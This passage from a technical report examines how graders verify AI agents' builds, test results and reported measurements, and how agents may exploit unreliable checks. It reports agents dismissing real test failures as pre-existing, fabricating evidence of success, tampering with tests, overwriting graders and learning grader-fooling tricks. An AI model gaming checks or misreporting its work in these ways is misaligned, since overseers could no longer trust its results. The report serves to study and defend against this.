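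Malka and colleagues argue that weaker standards may be unnecessary because Nix produces identical files for most of a very large package collection. That is a good reason to repair the build wherever its developers can. For existing Python releases, canonicalization is more practical, provided the rebuilder keeps the original files and records which differences the tool ignored. Daleq4py keeps such a record, so a reviewer can examine each decision.

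### Checking a program that an agent delivers

Suppose an agent delivers a compiled chat server and says it was built from a particular version of the source code. The grader obtains that source independently, builds it in a clean environment with the stated tools, and compares the hashes of the two files. A match confirms the claim, because it shows that the source and build tools account for everything in the delivered file. A compromised compiler could still put the same backdoor in both copies, so the grader has to get its compiler from a trusted supplier rather than from the agent.

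The source also needs checking. In 2024, researchers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library used in almost all Linux distributions. As Sharma and colleagues explain, the backdoor was in the official release archives but not in the project's public repository. A reproducible build from one of those archives would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with one made from the repository would have revealed a difference. That difference alone would not have proved tampering, because release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, although Sharma and colleagues consider such a mismatch certain evidence of it.

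If the agent's program doesn't match, the grader can narrow down the reason:

1. It builds the source several times itself. If its own copies differ, the build isn't reproducible, and the mismatch with the agent's copy says little about tampering. Two matching copies don't guarantee the opposite: a build that writes two items in random order will match half the time.
2. If its copies agree, it repeats the build in the agent's folder, with the same package versions and container image. This step resolved the mismatches for CCF and Gramine.
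3. If the files still differ, it uses diffoscope to find out where.

The third step can limit how much a person has to inspect. When Solarin rebuilt an official container image for the Go programming language, the overall hash was different, but three of the image's five layers matched, including the one with the Go tools. The other two differed in size by nine bytes and two bytes. Such small differences make an innocent cause more likely but don't prove it, since changing a single byte can disable a security check.

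Even a careful investigation may not find the cause of a mismatch. Wilde and colleagues recovered the original build folder of Mystikos, a system for running Linux programs in protected memory, but using it did not produce a matching hash. The file system also affected the hash, and the developers did not reply to questions.

A mismatch is much stronger evidence of tampering if the build has a long record of matching. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one release in 10,000 is tampered with, but that only 0.1% of rebuilds of untampered releases differ. A mismatch then raises the chance of tampering to about 1 in 11. Debian's published packages come closer to having such a record than most agents' work does, because other people have already rebuilt many of them from recorded environments.

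For a new program, a grader can often avoid the problem by building the submitted source itself and testing that build instead of the agent's compiled copy. The revised SWE-Bench Pro grader similarly applies an agent's patch to a fresh image. This doesn't work when the container itself is the result, as in many Terminal-Bench tasks. If the agent installed and changed software by typing commands, there may be no complete set of instructions to rerun. The grader can use a hash to confirm that the container hasn't changed since submission, but the hash doesn't show how the agent made it.

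### Identical files can still give different test results

Rebuilding the chat server identically doesn't make its test reliable, because an overloaded machine can still make the program start slowly. Two identical programs can also receive different random numbers, run their threads in a different order or get different replies from a website.

Making an image reproducible can cause a test to fail. Python saves compiled copies of its modules to speed up later starts, but these contain timestamps by default, so Solarin's recipe deletes them. The chat server in the earlier example started too slowly for its test because a rebuilt image lacked these copies. Following the recipe would make the image easier to reproduce, but that test would then fail in every fresh container.

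Hermetic builds prevent some of the failures described in earlier sections, such as those caused by new package releases or unavailable download servers. But a grader has to allow for correct solutions that need different inputs, or it will reject them as consistently as the package store built from reference patches did.

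## Rerunning experiments whose result is a number

Agents often report measurements, such as a model's accuracy, its loss (a measure of prediction error) or the speedup from a code change. Repeating the experiment correctly can still give a slightly different number. A grader that accepts only an exact match can therefore reject correct work, while one that allows a margin may accept a false claim that falls inside it. Choosing the margin requires knowing how much the result normally varies, and why.

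### Why the same calculation gives different numbers

Computers store most non-integers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), eight numbers whose exact sum is zero gave 102 different totals when a program added them in random orders.

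Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, split long sums among many cores. Some routines used in training add each core's part as soon as it is ready, so the total depends on the order in which the cores finish.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab traced this to changes in how many requests the server processes together, not to the effect above, which many people had blamed. The model's routines add numbers in a fixed order for a given number of requests, but that order can change when the number does. A prompt's answer can therefore change with other people's traffic.

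The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the routines to split each sum the same way regardless of the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical.

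This made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. The lab then cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same method to SGLang, a program for serving language models.

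The method guarantees identical answers only with the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that using a different number or version of GPUs can change a model's answers and accuracy. A grader whose GPUs differ from the agent's therefore can't expect an exact match.

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the model's initial values and shuffle the training data. A program generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed produces the same numbers. A rerun with the same seed can confirm that the agent's reported result came from its program, but only runs with other seeds show whether that result was typical.

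### How far apart two honest results can be

Suppose an agent claims an accuracy of 92.0%, and the grader reruns the experiment with three new seeds and gets 91.2, 91.6 and 91.1. All three are below the claim, but that doesn't make the claim false. A 95% prediction interval is a range calculated so that it will contain the next result 95% of the time, if results are independent and normally distributed:

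mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that accounts for estimating s from only a few runs. The three reruns have a mean of 91.3 and a standard deviation of 0.26, and t is 4.30. The interval is 90.0 to 92.6, so the reruns can't refute the claim.

The agent reported a single run, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean is the wrong test of its claim. That interval estimates the average over many seeds. It would run only from 90.6 to just under 92.0 and exclude the claim.

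The prediction interval extends five standard deviations on either side of the mean with three runs and 2.4 with ten, so three runs can reveal only large exaggerations. If seven runs had the same mean and standard deviation as these three, the claim would fall just outside the interval. Even with unlimited runs, the interval would still extend about two standard deviations each way, because individual results vary that much. An agent that tried 20 seeds and reported only the best would typically claim about 91.8, well inside the interval from three runs.

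### CORE-Bench: grading against repeated runs

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) used this interval to grade agents on reproducing published research. An agent receives a paper's code and data, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy. The researchers had already run the code for each of the 90 papers three times. A numerical answer is correct if it falls within the 95% prediction interval from those runs, and a task counts as solved only if every answer is correct. At the hardest level, where the agent has to install all the software itself, the best agent in 2024 solved 21% of tasks.

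The researchers chose papers whose results varied little between runs, and only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that changed. For the other 164, the three results were identical, so their standard deviation was zero and the interval had no width. A tiny rounding difference was then enough to make a correct answer fail.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported in December 2025 that correcting nine tasks raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Some of the nine had failed because of rounding, and others because their questions allowed more than one valid answer. One was impossible because a data set was no longer online. These errors had been hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because few attempts got far enough to be affected.

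Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then examined agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks at the hardest level. Their examples, which also draw on a companion set of tasks, include several causes of false rejection:

- One question had the same answer in all three original runs. When several agents failed it without any apparent mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.
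- One program set its seed at the beginning of the script. An agent that ran only the relevant calculation skipped that line and got different random numbers.
- One answer changed when the agent used Python 3.12 and newer libraries instead of the paper's Python 3.6.

Twenty tasks, including four of the 15 with errors, had shortcuts that could lead to false acceptances. For example, an agent could guess the label of a blue line from the order in which the plotting library assigns colours. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) also found models guessing that a p-value was "<0.05" because scientific papers often report that.

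The corrected version has 39 tasks and slightly wider intervals that allow for rounding. The best agent solved all 39, and the next four solved 38 each. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the tasks come from CodeOcean, a website whose projects are already known to run, so these results don't show that agents can reproduce almost any paper.

### PaperBench: running the agent's script on a fresh machine

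*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, in which agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Each submission must include a script that runs all the experiments. When the agent has finished, the grader copies the submission to a fresh machine with a GPU and runs the script for up to 12 hours. This separates results that the script produces from any that the agent had already saved.

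A language model then judges the submission against a list of criteria, 8,316 in total for the 20 papers. Some criteria concern the code, some concern whether an experiment ran, and some concern whether the results match the paper. A result criterion can describe a trend instead of an exact number. For example, one requires that removing part of a method lowers the average score for every combination of model, data set and training method.

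A criterion that states a trend doesn't need a margin, but a single rerun can still get the trend wrong. Suppose the full method is better by 0.3 points on average, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.26, as in the earlier example. One run of each version will put them in the wrong order 21% of the time. If the criterion requires the trend to hold in all four of four independent combinations, a correct replication will satisfy it 39% of the time.

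The judge can also accept results it should reject. It has access to the source code when it assesses the code and whether the experiments ran, but not when it assesses the results. A program that printed invented numbers could therefore satisfy a result criterion, though it should fail the others. Compared with human experts' decisions, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83.

The judge cost about $66 per submission. Starace and colleagues also offer a version that assesses only the code and never runs the script, which reduces the cost to about $10. However, the scores of OpenAI's o1 model on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. Researchers still use the cheaper version to save money, as in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025).

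The agents' scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes, which suggests that most attempted little of the original computation. Better agents may produce scripts that take much longer to check.

### The NanoGPT speedrun: proving a result across runs

In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The final loss varies between runs, so the rules in *modded nanogpt*, the project's code repository, require enough runs to show that the average loss is at or below 3.28 with p < 0.01. If the true average were exactly 3.28, fewer than one set of runs in 100 would look this good by chance.

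A standard test divides the margin below the target by the uncertainty of the average:

t = (3.28 − average loss) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Suppose a new method has an average loss of 3.279 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Five runs give t = 2.2, below the 3.7 needed for significance, so the record doesn't count. With ten runs, the same average and standard deviation give t = 3.2, above the required 2.8, and the record counts.

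This rule protects against a lucky run, but someone who tries many methods may still find one that passes by chance, as with picking the best of many attempts. A fresh set of runs for the chosen method would expose most false records. As another safeguard, the guide to *record submissions* for OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a similar contest, requires both p < 0.01 and an improvement of at least 0.005 in the loss.

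### Timing a speed claim

The speedrun's significance test applies to the loss, but the ranking depends on time, which is also subject to error. When the organisers changed their timing rules in early 2025, the time for the same record rose by 3.8 seconds, from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. By May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds, only 0.6 seconds faster than the previous one.

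A program's running time depends partly on what the computer has just been doing. Data left in fast memory can speed up the next run, while heat or other programs can slow it down. Melis (2026), in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, argues that averaging more runs doesn't reliably remove these effects, because all the runs may share similar conditions. Melis therefore recommends comparing programs within one experiment rather than across experiments.

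For example, suppose an agent's patch reduces a program's running time from 10.0 to 9.8 seconds, but the computer heats up and runs everything 5% slower in the second half of the test. If the grader times the old version first and the new one afterwards, the new version takes 10.3 seconds and appears slower. If the grader alternates between them, the old version averages 10.25 seconds and the new one 10.05, so the 2% improvement is visible.

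Melis's decision rule selects a program as the fastest only if there is strong enough evidence that it is faster than every alternative, and otherwise makes no decision. The rule also adjusts for the number of comparisons, so choosing among six programs with 95% confidence requires 99% confidence in each of the five comparisons with the winner.

The method assumes that changes in the computer affect all the programs similarly. That may not hold if one program uses much more memory than another and so is affected more when memory is busy.

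One of the speedrun's tracks avoids timing noise by counting training steps instead of seconds. Competitors may change the optimizer, which adjusts the model during training, and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked on this track for two weeks, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU hours. The better agent lowered the human record of 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents supported two earlier results of about 2,950 steps with eight and 31 runs respectively. Step counts are easier to verify than times, but they don't show whether training is faster, because a more complicated optimizer may take longer per step.

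### False rejection, false acceptance and cost

CORE-Bench accepts any number that the repeated runs don't contradict, so random variation between runs makes it easier for the agent to pass. In the speedrun, variation makes passing harder for the competitor, because the repeated runs have to support the result. For example, the three accuracies of 91.2, 91.6 and 91.1 are compatible with a single result of 92.0, but at the speedrun's significance level they show only that the long-run average is at least 90.2.

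| Design | Main cause of false rejection | Main cause of false acceptance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Intervals that are too narrow | Guesses, shortcuts and wide intervals | Three runs per paper, reused for every agent |
| PaperBench | Small effects and errors by the judge | Errors by the judge | One rerun of up to 12 hours and about $66 per submission |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Too few runs | Testing many variants | Several full training runs per record |

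CORE-Bench's approach requires the least computation when many agents attempt the same task, but it needs a known answer. A new result has none, so the grader has to run the agent's experiment. The speedrun's approach is then the most convincing of the three, and it is practical when each run is short. Ten runs of 81 seconds on eight GPUs use less than two GPU hours of training time, but ten runs of a week each are usually impractical.

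Agents can also make checking faster. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. They took about twice as long without an agent's help, and five of their 25 unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit.

### When the number is right but the conclusion is wrong

None of these designs checks whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose an agent reports that its new method scores 92.0 and the standard method 90.5, but the agent carefully tuned only the new one. Reruns will confirm both scores even if the difference comes entirely from the tuning. Siegel and colleagues state that CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the output of a paper's code, not whether the paper's results are correct.

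Prime Intellect saw a similar mistake. When its agents tested a new optimizer, they did not always readjust basic settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They abandoned some methods that might have worked with better settings. The poor results were probably repeatable, but they didn't show that the methods were bad. Even a valid speedrun record may not apply elsewhere. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* notes that the contest can't detect effects that depend on a model's size.

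Checking a conclusion requires examining the experiment's design as well as its output. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to 15 recent scientific papers. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the same 135 submissions, a language model assessed their integrity, completeness and scientific quality. The integrity checks included comparing the reported numbers with recorded outputs and the described method with the code.

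Only 21 submissions passed every integrity check, and none passed all three parts of the assessment. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, but it also judged the submissions, so it may have favoured its own work. Lowering the requirement to 90% of the integrity checks raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 73% to 87%, but six of the nine agents still had no passing submission.

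## Whether agents exploit unreliable checks

Most of the wrong verdicts described so far were accidents. But an agent and the process that trains or selects it can also gain from a grader's mistakes, even if nobody planned this. The table lists four ways this could happen, what each would look like in the records, and a harmless explanation for each pattern.

| Way of gaining | Sign in the records | Harmless explanation |
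|---|---|---|
| Calling a real failure flaky | The test fails on every rerun with the agent's patch and passes without it | The agent misread the test output |
| Repeating a check until it passes | Several runs of one test with no edits in between, stopping at the first pass | The agent was finding out whether the test was flaky |
| Submitting work whose result varies | The patch passes for the agent or the grader and fails elsewhere, while the reference patch is stable | The patch has a timing bug, or the machines differ |
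| Training or selection that favours lucky passes | Rewarded work does worse when someone grades it again | The environment has changed since the first verdict |

Tampering with the tests is a separate problem, because it works even when every test is stable. NIST, the US standards agency, quotes the evaluator METR on models that raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the graders used for training. In one of these studies, the small model Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite its grader in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

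### Calling a real failure flaky

The closest evidence comes from *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026), in which ten coding agents built software features in two to ten stages. Each agent built on its own earlier code and never saw the results of the hidden tests. In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran itself failed. In 321 of these (87%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 cases.

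"Unrelated or pre-existing" covers more than "flaky", and some of the agents' claims were probably true. Jhanglani and colleagues found more signs of possible flakiness in agents' tests than in people's, so agents may have good reason to distrust some failures. Of the stages that ended with a failed test, 45% still passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. But at least 155 of the 321 dismissals must have come from stages that failed the hidden tests, although the dismissed failure wasn't necessarily the cause.

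Running the test on a stage's starting code can also mislead, because after the first stage that code includes the agent's own earlier mistakes. Wang and colleagues traced 73% of failed later stages at least partly to such mistakes. So an agent can be right that a failure existed before the current stage and still be responsible for it. Comparing with the code from before the agent's first change would show whether it is.

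If the failure might be flaky, one run of each version isn't enough. Suppose a tester runs the test five times with the patch and five times without it, alternating between them, and it fails every time with the patch and passes every time without it. If the patch made no difference and the runs were independent, five failures in ten runs would all occur with the patch only once in 252 times. The comparison is worth making even for a test with a history of flakiness, since such tests also caught many of the real faults in Chromium.

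### Repeating a check until it passes

An agent told to continue until the tests pass has an obvious reason to rerun a failed test, but the studies of agents' behaviour discussed here document no clear case of an agent doing this and reporting only the pass.

These studies could easily have missed agents that rerun a test until it passes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe overselling, such as claiming success after reading a failed test, in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat. If an agent saw a test fail twice and pass once, then wrote "tests pass", the paper's rules could count that as either an accurate report or a hidden error. FeatureArc recorded the result of the last test run, so five attempts ending in a pass would look the same as a single pass. NIST also warns that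 its reviews of agents' logs can miss cheating.

An agent's own tests can pass while the grader's fail for reasons other than luck. In FeatureArc, 74% of stages ended with the agent passing a test of its own, but only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined 239 failures in which the agent's tests had covered every requirement and the preceding stage hadn't failed. Over half came from wrong logic or a misread specification, and another quarter from missed cases or incomplete work. Such faults would usually recur on every run. Rerunning the agent's last passing test on its unchanged work, and counting how often it fails, would test for luck more directly.

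Agents can also claim success without getting a pass. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs by command-line agents.

### Work whose result varies between runs

The known cases look accidental. Nothing suggests that agents deliberately made the SWE-bench Lite patches that depended on the order of a Python set, or the Django patches that passed on one machine and failed on another. The studies discussed here document no case of an agent deliberately exploiting an unreliable check.

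Verdicts alone can't establish intent, because a timing bug and a deliberate trick can produce the same mixture of passes and failures. The code may be more revealing, since a program that checks for signs of the grader and adjusts its behavior accordingly is hard to explain as a timing bug. The log may also show whether the agent knew its work was unreliable when it submitted it.

### When drift looks like cheating

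Ding and colleagues checked whether agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive had passed by changing the settings that control how tests run. Of the 6,006 archived patches, 1,291 changed a file that could affect testing, but in 1,203 of those the only such changes matched package versions that the grading software inserts during set-up.

The researchers then selected 59 patches that had passed in the archive, removed their changes to these files, and ran each one once. Fifty-three still passed and six failed. All six had also failed with the changes in place, on both machines used for the replay, so removing the changes gave no evidence of cheating. A comparison with the archived verdicts alone would have suggested that these six had passed only because of the altered settings.

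The missing network probably caused the six failures. They likely came from the nine Sphinx evaluations whose tests fetch a web page, which were the only archived passes that had failed all six reruns on the first machine.

Ding and colleagues had fixed a rule in advance that compared each rerun with the archive, so a single new failure could count as support for manipulation. A sound comparison runs the patch with and without the suspect changes, on the same machine and at about the same time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends this approach generally, changing one condition while keeping the agent's work fixed and seeing whether the failure persists. The check by Ding and colleagues doesn't clear every agent in the archive, since it ran each selected patch only once and left in place any changes already stored in the image.

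### Selecting the luckiest agent

A system that keeps the best of many agents can favour luck even if no agent does anything wrong. Suppose 80 equally good agents each attempt 200 tasks, and the grader in effect flips a coin on ten of them. Luck then gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.6 tasks, and the luckiest agent will score about four tasks above the average. Grading its work again should remove the advantage.

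The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent kept its lead in the replay, but the replay can't show whether a lucky pass helped an earlier agent gain descendants.

### Why random errors average out in training

Training makes many small adjustments, so an occasional wrong reward does not necessarily do lasting harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. They reversed some of the test results during training, then evaluated the model on 90 other problems, using accurate results.

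In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of every attempt in a group together. The model's average score was 0.890 with accurate results and stayed within one percentage point of that at error rates up to 20%. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and much lower from 40%. Because these estimates are uncertain (at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8), the researchers don't claim a general threshold.

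The arithmetic explains why the model could still learn. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every attempt's advantage, A, so training pushes the model the wrong way. If this happens with probability e, the average is:

average advantage = (1 − e) × A + e × (−A) = (1 − 2e) × A

At an error rate of 20%, about 80 of every 100 equal pushes go in the right direction and 20 in the wrong one. The net effect is 60 pushes in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 8, so the average push keeps 60% of its strength. At an error rate of 50%, the pushes cancel out on average. This calculation is approximate because real training limits the size of each update.

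But flaky tests rarely reverse a whole group of results. An overloaded machine may make one attempt fail without affecting the others. A network outage may make them all fail, and the model then learns nothing from the group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of results separately for each attempt, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 or 0.854, depending on whether they reversed all of an attempt's tests together. Reversing whole groups at the same rate gave 0.891. Separate errors distort comparisons within a group, for example when one correct patch fails while seven others pass. Each of those two settings had only two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

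The error rates also don't apply to larger test suites. Plesner and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, whereas a SWE-bench patch has to pass every test. If each of the 52 tests in a median SWE-bench task independently gave a wrong result 10% of the time, a correct patch would pass all of them in only 0.4% of runs.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate incorrect rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

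### When correct work stops paying better

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model what happens when false rejections and false acceptances have different rates. As before, correct work passes with probability p and wrong work with probability q. If b is the share of the model's attempts that are wrong, then:

speed at which b falls = η × (p − q) ÷ σ × b² × (1 − b)²

Here η sets the size of the training updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of wrong attempts falls if p is greater than q, and wrong attempts come to dominate if q is greater. If p and q are equal, the grader provides no useful training signal. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial errors and found the predicted change from learning to collapse where p equals q.

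The chat-server patch crashes on one start in three, so q is 2/3. If correct patches pass 95% of the time, the difference in pass rates is 0.28, and training still favours the correct patches. When half the attempts are wrong, the formula gives a training speed 36% of that with a perfect grader. Requiring a patch to pass all of three runs would raise this to 57%, while accepting a patch that passes at least one would cut it to 14%.

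In the theoretical model, errors only delay learning as long as p is greater than q. Real training stops after a limited time, so a delay can become a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that when p − q was 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Errors can therefore lower the score by different amounts even when p − q is the same.

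### Errors that a model can learn

Random errors average out because the model can't do anything to cause them. If a feature of an answer always earns an undeserved pass, each reward pushes the model towards that feature, so more training makes the problem worse.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two models on arithmetic problems with graders that sometimes gave wrong verdicts, either at random or whenever an answer had a certain feature. The table shows how often the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved new problems in one attempt.

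| Grader during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Randomly accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Randomly rejects half of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two words had different effects because the model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, but to use "python" it wrote something resembling a computer program and made up the output.

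Models can also learn to avoid false rejections that are repeatable. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still improved at arithmetic. The other model, OLMo3-7B, inserted repeated words that caused errors in the language detector. This makes it more plausible that a coding agent could learn to avoid new packages if its grader always rejects patches that need them.

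Training with tests that make repeatable errors doesn't always teach a model a trick that works on other tasks, though. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests accepted some wrong programs every time, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new tasks, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the larger set, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

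Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the original tests had accepted and the larger set had rejected. Weighted by how often they occurred, about 48% were actually wrong. The share of rewards going to rejected programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The share probably didn't grow because the wrong programs relied on different gaps in different tasks, whereas the word "python" worked on every arithmetic problem. Two other small models gave similar results. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find a more general weakness.

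### Where flaky tests fall between the two

A flaky test behaves like random noise if its failures are unrelated to the submitted work, but if the work affects the chance of passing, a model can learn what passes more often. Suppose a correct chat-server patch loads all the user accounts before opening the port, and this delay makes it pass only 40% of its runs on an overloaded machine. A wrong patch skips loading the accounts, starts faster and passes 90%. Both verdicts vary by chance, but q is now greater than p, so training would favour the wrong patch.

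Egashira and colleagues also tested rewards that weren't guaranteed. When "python" made a wrong answer pass 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen got worse at first, then began to recover after about 100 of 500 training steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally.

The rewards partly explain this. Once a model solves 85% of problems honestly, a trick that works half the time earns less reward. But both models began by solving only about 20%, when the trick would have earned more, so the result must also depend on how often the model tries the trick early in training.

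By the same reasoning, even an unreliable trick could be attractive on very hard tasks. If honest attempts succeed 2% of the time and a certain kind of wrong patch passes 10% of its runs by luck, the wrong patch earns five times as much reward on average. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in tampering experiments, where models returned to cheating most readily when rewards for honest attempts were scarce.

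No training experiment has tested whether coding agents learn to exploit naturally flaky tests. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agents' work. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Their main conclusion, that the kind of grading error matters more than the error rate, fits the experiments described here but may need revision for agents that work for hours.

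### Defences and their costs to honest agents

The simplest defence is to fix the number of grading runs before seeing any results, and to use that number whether the first run passes or fails. With the earlier pass rates of 95% for correct work and 20% for wrong work, requiring at least two passes in three runs rejects 0.7% of correct work and accepts 10% of wrong work. Grading then takes three times as much compute as a single run.

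Fixing the number of runs per patch doesn't help much if the agent can keep resubmitting. Under the majority rule, a wrong patch has a 42% chance of passing at least one of five separate gradings. The grader therefore also needs to limit submissions per task, since even a trivial edit produces a different patch. An honest agent then loses the chance to correct a mistake that only the grader's environment reveals. Giving the agent a copy of the grader's image to practise on would reduce this problem.

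The rule for identifying outages should be one that the agent's work can't trigger. Some training systems exclude attempts that end in an infrastructure failure, so that honest agents aren't penalized for outages. But if a wrong patch can crash the container and the system counts the crash as an infrastructure failure, the agent that wrote the patch also avoids a penalty. Identifying outages from the host machine's records would be safer, although it would miss some that affected only one container.

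Keeping every result makes it possible to detect selective reporting. The agent's log should include the runs it made before submitting, with the code version for each. Penalising repeated runs would discourage useful checks, because an honest agent that runs a test five times to diagnose flakiness will leave much the same log as one that reruns it hoping for a lucky pass. It is fairer to check whether the agent reported all five results.

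A fresh environment removes any leftover changes that helped the work pass. It can also lack something that correct work needs, as happened with the package store built from reference patches.

Builders of training tasks should avoid the any-pass rule too. Ding and colleagues mention a training system that retries a failed reference patch up to ten times. A task whose reference patch passes only half its runs would almost always pass this check, and its tests might then reject about half of the correct attempts. Requiring the reference patch to pass every one of a fixed number of runs would exclude more of these tasks, but it would also leave fewer tasks involving networks and timing.

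Occasional checks by a more reliable grader can limit what a model learns from a weak one. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect grader every ten steps largely repaired training that had stalled, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct answers. Coding agents have no perfect grader, and the nearest substitute is a larger test suite with careful human review, which would be expensive to use that often.
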